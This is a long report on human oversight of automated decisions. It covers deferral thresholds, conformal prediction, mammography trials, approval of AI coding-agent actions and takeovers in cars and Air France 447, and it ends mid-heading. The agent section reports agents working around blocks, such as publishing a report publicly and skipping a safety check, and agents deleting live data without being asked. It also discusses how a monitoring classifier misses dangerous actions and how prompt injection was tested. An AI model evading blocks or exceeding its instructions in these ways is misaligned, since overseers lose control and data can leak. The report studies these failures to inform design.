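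| Method | Coverage | Machine's accuracy on cases it kept | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the confidence of separate models | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Learn to defer in a second stage of training | 60.8% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| Learn to defer, with missing human decisions filled in | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

The first method was no more accurate than the person alone, but it left the person only a fifth of the pictures. The last method was the most accurate, but it left the person nearly half. Which is better depends on how much mistakes matter compared with saving the person's time.

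The table also implies that the person was right on only about 91 to 93 percent of the pictures they received, because the machine had kept many of the easy ones. An organisation that uses its staff's average error rate in the rule will therefore refer too many cases. If people in the invented office were wrong on 12 percent of the uncertain cases instead of 8 percent, the cut-off should be 86 percent confidence, not 90.

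### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is another way to decide which cases to refer. Instead of a single answer, the machine gives a set of answers, which is larger when it is less certain. A hospital that wanted the set to contain the right diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 999 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each case.
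3. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 30 percent.
4. For each new patient, put every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30 percent into the set.
5. Let the machine decide if the set contains exactly one diagnosis, and otherwise refer the patient to a physician.

If the model gives pneumonia 85 percent and no other diagnosis more than 10, the set contains only pneumonia and the machine decides. If it gives pneumonia 55 percent and heart failure 35, the set contains both and a physician takes over. When there are many possible diagnoses, sometimes none reaches 30 percent, so the set is empty and a physician also takes over.

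The 90 percent guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, as long as new patients resemble the 999 earlier ones. But it is an average over all patients. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, and all 100 permitted misses fall among them. The machine would then be wrong in 14 percent of the cases it decides. A hospital needs a guarantee for those cases, so it should check their error rate separately. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give error guarantees for systems that can withhold an answer.

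### Where deferral fails

Chow's rule depends on calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is right only 85 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence, the invented office will let it keep cases that should go to a person. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. For example, a tool that is overconfident only when it calls something normal could need 97 percent confidence for that answer and 90 percent for any other.

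An organisation can check calibration by grouping past cases by confidence and counting the errors in each group. Miscalibration matters most near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 90 percent, a model that reports 99 percent confidence when it should report 94 is still right not to defer.

A model's confidence is less useful for cases unlike the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart, for example because the data lack necessary information. More training data of the same kind may not help. Novelty rejection is for cases too different from the training data, perhaps because of a broken sensor, a gradual change in the population or an attempt to fool the model.

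A model may give a confident answer to a novel case because nothing in its training lowers its confidence on such cases. Designers can put a filter in front of the model to compare each new case with the training data. The filter can catch an image from an unfamiliar X-ray machine, but it can't detect an ambiguous image from a familiar one, because it doesn't use the model's output. A system that has to handle both problems therefore needs a confidence threshold as well as a filter.

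Neither will catch a confident error on an ordinary-looking case, such as the cancers that the German tool rated normal. A stricter threshold for "normal" might have caught some of these, but would have sent many more healthy women's images for full attention. Such errors are another reason to keep checking a sample of the cases that a machine decides alone.

Some cases are hard for both people and machines. If both would be wrong 40 percent of the time, the rule leaves the decision to the machine, because a referral would take a person's time without making an error less likely. The arithmetic is correct, but a patient with a 40 percent chance of a wrong diagnosis needs more information, for example from a biopsy or another scan. The system should be able to request it, as well as decide or defer.

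Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets 22.6 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. For a simulated person, the gap was only 3 points. When the system decided whether to defer by comparing the classifier's confidence with the person's, the gap grew to 44.9 points. An organisation therefore has to test the combined system for bias, even if it has already tested the parts.

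### Language models

These methods suit a machine that picks from a fixed list and gives a probability for each answer. A language model instead writes text, and one paragraph can contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. The model assigns probabilities to words, but a low probability may only mean that the sentence could be phrased in several good ways.

To estimate a model's confidence, designers can ask it how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Agreement can also come from text already in the model's context, as it did when GPT-4 was given clinicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Designers who repeat a question should therefore keep earlier answers out of the model's context.

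A model's accuracy doesn't show how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two systems are both right in 83 percent of cases, as Microsoft's MAI-DxO was on a set of difficult cases, and each refers the 20 percent with the lowest confidence to physicians. If all of the first system's errors are among those cases, physicians see them all. If the second system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, physicians see only a fifth of its errors, and nearly 14 of every 100 patients get a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks. Anyone who plans to use a language model this way needs to know its error rate at each level of confidence, on the kind of cases it will handle.

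*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients after a consultation, including patients with cognitive disabilities or poor sight. To avoid relying on the model's own confidence, the system uses automated checks to measure the text's readability and whether it preserves the original's meaning and facts. A person must review the text before release if it fails a check, if it contains a safety-critical passage or if uncertainty is high. For example, the system sends instructions to a reviewer if they contradict the recorded dose or leave out a safety warning.

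Checking a dose against a record is more reliable than asking a model whether it got the dose right. The other checks are weaker, since a text can score well for readability and still confuse the patient. Jerry and colleagues therefore treat the scores only as warnings. They have built the system but report no results from users, and they say researchers still need to test how well the automated signals match people's judgements.

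### CoDoC: a test on old records

The evidence is better in medical imaging. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google system that learns when an existing diagnostic tool should defer to a clinician, without changing the tool. It learns from the tool's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. A few hundred cases are typically enough, and CoDoC does not require the images.

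CoDoC uses these records to work out whether the tool or the clinician was more accurate at each level of the tool's confidence. It usually accepts the tool's very low and very high scores and sends cases with scores in the middle to a clinician. On a large British mammography dataset, it reduced false positives by 25 percent compared with common clinical practice, without missing any cancers that practice had found. In simulations where the tool could decide some cases alone, clinicians had to read only about a third of all cases.

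CoDoC cannot distinguish two cases with the same score, even if a clinician would find one easy and the other nearly impossible. Its results also come entirely from historical data, in which clinicians read easy and hard cases mixed together. In practice, clinicians would receive mostly hard cases, and they might read an image differently if they knew that the machine's prediction was uncertain.

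### PRAIM: two cut-offs in the German programme

The German PRAIM study tested a similar arrangement in working clinics, except that radiologists still read every examination. The tool's developers used older screening data to choose two cut-offs for its score. Examinations below the lower cut-off were tagged "normal", and those above the upper one triggered a warning if the radiologist judged them normal. The developers expected about 60 percent of examinations to fall below the lower cut-off and 1.5 percent above the upper one, and the actual shares were close.

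The upper cut-off worked as a safety net. In the AI group of 260,739 women, the warnings that radiologists accepted led to 541 recalls, which found the 204 cancers already mentioned. About 38 percent of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5 percent of all recalls in the group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and may have flagged some of the cancers anyway. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right, though following those women for two to three years should show how many turned out to have cancer.

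After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The study did not directly measure how much work the tool saved.

Some radiologists also used the tool in a way its designers had not planned for, reading the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switching to their usual viewer for the rest. The usual viewer could enlarge all four images at once, and consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same software. But the safety net worked only in the AI viewer, so radiologists could not receive a warning about any of the 3,140 control-group examinations that scored above the upper cut-off.

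### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM because it assigned women to the two groups at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial used software called Transpara to score each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to a second radiologist. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations scoring 8 or above, but radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their reading.

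Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers. The table combines both papers with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
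|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher than with standard reading. It narrowly succeeded, since the margin of error around the 12 percent reduction ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore shows that cutting readings by 44 percent did not make screening much worse at preventing interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that screening improved.

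The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 65 may be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next round, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these were high-grade, which makes them more likely to spread.

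MASAI, often described as a triage system, gave cases more human attention when the software rated their cancer risk as high, not when the software was uncertain. A score of 10 meant a high risk of cancer, and the software could assign it with high confidence. The trial supports giving risky cases more human attention. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, it doesn't test what happens when low-risk cases get no human attention.

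The study by Hernström and colleagues also can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of showing them the scores and marks. The researchers displayed the scores hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. A machine's advice can make reviewers miss its errors, but here the researchers used its influence to try to improve reviewers' decisions.

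The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that people should keep the final decision, since recalling every flagged woman would have caused many more false alarms. The recall rate alone doesn't show whether any of the women the radiologists didn't recall had cancer.

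In the trial, 368 examinations had no score, mostly because the software had failed. These received the standard double reading, which was a sensible default.

Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial's results may not apply elsewhere. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

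The distribution of scores may also differ in other regions. The developers had calibrated the software to give about 10 percent of examinations a score of 10, but in the trial only 7.2 percent got one. If 15 percent got a 10 in another region, that region would need about twice as many second readings as the trial did. A region can estimate its share by running the software on its own past examinations before it decides how many radiologists it needs.

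## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions during a single task, so its designers have to decide which ones should require a person's approval. Most of the evidence comes from programming, and much of it from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, has published data on how people supervise it.

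### Four forms of approval

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete old customer records from a database. The agent can show the developer each command for approval before running it, or list the planned steps in advance for the developer to accept, change or reject. The developer can also set a standing rule, such as letting the agent run tests without asking. Alternatively, the agent can finish the job and then present the result for review, as programmers often do with a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues inspect before adding it to the shared code.

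Each form shows the person something different. A command is exact but may reveal little about its purpose. A plan explains the purpose, but the agent may depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A standing rule works only in situations its author thought of. Reviewing the result suits a pull request, because the shared code stays the same until somebody accepts the change. It would not protect the customer records, which would be gone before anyone looked.

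### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for an agent's user, in order of increasing agent autonomy.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks, takes over at any time |
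| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, confirms or rejects |
| Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off |

Their example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. An operator does the research and gets suggested search terms from the agent. A consultant tells the agent which topics to explore further. The agent contacts an approver only when, say, a website requires a login or the report's format needs confirmation. An observer receives the finished report.

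Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

The roles describe what users can do, which may differ from what they do. An approver who accepts everything gives the agent nearly as much freedom as an observer would. Similarly, Feng and colleagues consider an agent that could earn money by itself after one simple approval about as risky as one that needs no approval. They leave open how to keep approvers from approving actions without reviewing them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

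They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Testers would find an agent's level by first letting it work alone, then giving it more and more help until it performed well enough. This test would measure how much help the agent needs, but not how carefully its users would check its work.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented.

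Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people approve by reflex, which is often called approval fatigue. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The contrast with plans is more informative, because the same users do push back on some requests. But a developer may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well people spot dangerous plans.

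Being asked about every action also led many users to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Many of these rules were far broader than they looked. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. At some point, 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

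### An experiment with planted commands

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

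The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time (143 of 1,053). An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands (937). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's block rate stayed the same.

The fall suggests fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session people approved about five in six dangerous commands. One likely reason is that they were busy with something else. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to do their own work while overseeing the agent, and divided attention also made people miss failures in the flight simulations.

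Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped, because they rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6 percent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116. The testers and the check evidently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others.

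The 13.6 percent may not apply to every developer. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers who know their own systems might recognise a dangerous command more easily. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. It reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25 percent more pull requests. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless one.

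Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check.

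This comparison covers real work, but users chose the mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they would not show which mode caused more harm overall if the safety systems flagged one mode's sessions more readily than the other's.

### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how the check works.

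Auto mode first sorts actions by how much damage they could do. Reading and searching files needs no check because it changes nothing. Editing files inside the project doesn't need one either, because developers can review and undo the edits with version control. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow the action. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.

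The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could present a dangerous action as safe or as already approved by the user. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could hide instructions (prompt injection). A separate filter looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them. Anthropic tested versions of the classifier that received more information, and they were worse at judging when the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

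More than 20 rules describe what the classifier should block, such as destroying data irreversibly, switching off logging, or sending internal data to a service the user never mentioned. Users can add their own. The classifier interprets permission narrowly, so a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a project) does not authorise deleting them en masse.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the session instead. The classifier is meant never to approve sending code or passwords outside. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

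### Misses, needless blocks and shared blind spots

The classifier checks each action with a fast filter that errs toward blocking, then rechecks flagged actions with a slower second stage. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
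|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. Using the filter alone would be safer until needless blocks reached the limit of 20 and the prompts returned. This would happen after about 235 harmless actions with the filter alone, which blocks 8.5 percent of them, and after about 5,000 with both stages, which block 0.4 percent. A team working on something dangerous might still prefer the filter alone.

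Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. People also look better in these cases than in the experiment, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In some of them, therefore, a person caught what the classifier would have allowed. Anthropic accepts that switching to auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

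In most of the misses examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who sees the command can settle the question immediately because they know what they meant, and a human check is worthwhile when it adds this sort of outside information.

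The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the agent. When Anthropic wrote the engineering article, the classifier ran on one of the company's Claude models, so similar training may have led to the same errors in both. If both treated a database with "test" in its name as containing no real data, hiding the agent's explanation would not help the classifier catch the mistake. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, but the only sure way to find out is to count how many of the agent's errors each model catches.

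Outside tests give mixed evidence of how much the check adds. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average when the models ran without permission checks, so auto mode had little left to stop.

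Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers rely on. People caught few dangerous commands in the experiment, but an error in production does much more harm, so even a low catch rate can justify a review. A developer examining one important change may also do better than a tester who is repeatedly interrupted. Ideally, the person's review would add to the automated check instead of replacing it.

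### How experienced users supervise an agent

In February 2026, before auto mode became the default, Anthropic published measurements of how people used Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work an agent does before handing back to the user), compared with 5 percent for new users.

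One explanation is that experienced users move from being in the loop, where they approve each step, to being on the loop, where they watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. But interruptions may also increase partly because users who have turned off the approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by rejecting a command, so they have to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early, or may take on harder tasks. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which carries Anthropic's text, adds that some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

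Watching an agent work is practical when its turns are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch closely for that long, and an organisation that runs agents overnight has nobody watching.

### Fewer prompts, with better information

Prompts should be rare, because people pay less attention to each one as the number grows and may turn them off. In the experiment, people caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 prompts, but even early on they missed most of them. Designers therefore also have to choose the right moments to prompt people and give them something they can judge.

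The best time to ask for human approval is just before an agent takes an action that can't be undone or that affects the outside world, such as sending an email, making a payment or publishing code. A developer can restore a file that an agent edited badly, but no one can retrieve a customer list sent to the wrong address. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether a developer has unsaved work before allowing a command that would discard it, and whether code is going to a private or a public destination. A list of dangerous commands isn't enough, because the same command can be routine in one case and cause a serious leak in another.

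An approval prompt should give the person information that doesn't come from the agent. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports resolving a conflict between two versions of some code by keeping the newer one. The person can't tell from the wording whether the report is honest or merely what gets approval. A reason such as "the older version still used a part of the system that we removed" is more useful, because someone can check it against the code. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice be recorded with the condition that would have led the agent to choose differently. The paper's examples come mostly from Lumbroso's own projects, and nobody has yet shown that such records help people catch more errors. Caution is also warranted because, in the experiments on explanations in dermatology, plausible reasons made lay people follow wrong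 advice more often.

For the customer records, a good prompt would show the number of records the command would delete, a few examples, the date of the last backup and the developer's original request. The computer can get all of this directly from the database and the conversation. If the developer asked to remove records more than ten years old and the examples include a customer who joined last month, the mistake is easy to see. An agent summarizing the command might have written only that it was removing old records.

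Designers can also make more actions reversible, which reduces the need for approval prompts. The agent could move the records to an archive for 30 days before deleting them. It could release a new version of a website to 1 percent of visitors first and restore the old version if errors increased. Pull requests already work this way for code. An Adobe team that maintains web pages for more than 90 countries lets its agents work in auto mode and has engineers review the finished pull requests.

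A person needs to be able to stop an agent mid-task. In the design by Feng and colleagues, the observer's only control is an off-switch. It has to halt everything the agent has started, including other agents working for it and jobs on other computers. Designers also have to decide what happens to unfinished work. If an agent has moved half of a company's accounts to a new system, stopping immediately could be worse than letting it finish the current account, so it should work in small steps, with a safe stopping point after each.

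### Failing a task instead of working around a rule

An agent that is blocked may look for a way around the block, which is sensible if finishing the task is all that matters. In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

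In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. The draft requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and to accept shutdown (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation (Daws, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, 2026). It has not yet used the draft in training, but intends the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

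Auto mode is less strict, because a blocked agent is supposed to look for a safer method but not evade the block. The two can be hard to tell apart. Saving the report to another internal drive would probably be a safer method, unless the first drive blocked the upload because the report was confidential. An agent that doesn't know the reason for a block can't be sure which of the two it is doing, so it should stop and ask.

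Microsoft's rule will sometimes make a model abandon useful work because of a badly written restriction. This usually does little harm, since a person can correct the restriction and restart the task. Models may also fail to follow a written code, so organisations will still need controls outside the model, such as withholding the password that would let an agent skip a safety check.

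## Handing control back to a person in an emergency

An AI agent that is unsure what to do can stop and wait for an answer, but a car on a motorway or an aircraft in cruise keeps moving while its automation hands over control, so the person has limited time to get ready. Researchers call the moment when a person resumes control a takeover.

### Time available and time needed

In a takeover, a person has to notice that something has changed, find out what is happening, choose a response and act on it. Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h while its driver reads a book, and its sensors detect a lorry stopped in the lane ahead. The driver has to hear the alarm, look up, recognise the lorry, check whether the next lane is free and decide whether to brake or steer. They also have to put down the book and get their hands and feet back to the controls.

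The takeover succeeds only if:

**time available > time to take over + time for the manoeuvre**

At 110 km/h, a car whose sensors detect a stationary lorry about 214 metres ahead will reach it in 7 seconds if nobody brakes. The driver has only 4.8 seconds to start braking, because hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared) takes about 67 metres. A driver who starts after 3 seconds stops 55 metres short of the lorry, while one who starts after 6 seconds hits it at about 80 km/h. At 130 km/h, with the same sensors, the driver would have only 3.3 seconds to start braking.

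### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

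Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds available, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A slow takeover can be a careful one, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

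The table gives some results from experiments that changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having had eyes closed | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
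| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and become less absorbed in other activities.

These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Most of the studies tested the same people several times, and practice made them faster. Nearly all used simulators. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Earlier reviews suggested that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds (306 metres at 110 km/h) seems adequate.

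Takeover time also measures only when a driver acts, not whether the action is right. Some studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Liang (2025) notes that drivers given more time generally take over more slowly but better.

### Out of the loop

A person who has only been watching a system may not know enough about the situation to take over well. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. They then made the program fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

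Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A navigator who works out a route has to consider where the ship is and what lies ahead, but can accept the program's answer without considering either. This would explain why telling people to pay attention is a weak remedy, since someone can watch a display attentively without working anything out.

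Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. Complex automation and a poor mental model of it make both harder. The slides give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

One proposed remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels between manual and fully automatic control as a way to keep operators involved. How well this works for professionals is uncertain, because more automation improved situation awareness in Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear plant simulator.

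### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators.

The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked them. The speed readings no longer matched, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. One of the two co-pilots said "I have the controls" almost immediately, a fast takeover by the measure used in driving experiments.

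The aircraft also began to respond differently to the controls. On an A330, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law. If the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, they lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Normal law limits this angle, so the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the computers reject the speed readings, they switch to alternate law, which has a stall warning but no stall protection.

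The pilot made large corrections to keep the wings level and raised the nose, to as much as 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot to descend, but the pilot did not lower the nose enough. The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start, and it began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell at some 10,000 feet per minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when recovery was already doubtful. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

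The original fault was brief. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The engines and control surfaces worked throughout.

The handover made the fault much harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but displayed no message that made this clear to the crew. Instead, the screen listed consequences such as the loss of the automatic throttle. It displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared, and at times directed the pilot to raise the nose.

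The stall warning was misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wings' angle as invalid and turned the warning off. So the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again.

The crew also made serious mistakes. The pilot's nose-up inputs took the aircraft into a climb and then into the stall. Both co-pilots remarked that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Holding a suitable pitch and thrust would have given them time to work out the fault.

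BEA found that crews in earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise had made some of the same mistakes. They did not use the emergency manoeuvre and often thought the stall warning was false. The co-pilots of flight 447 had never practised the procedure for lost airspeed, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The airline and manufacturer therefore had some reason to expect a poor response. But the earlier crews had not strayed far from their flight paths, so the handover doesn't fully explain why the crew of flight 447 did.

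### Uber's test car in Tempe

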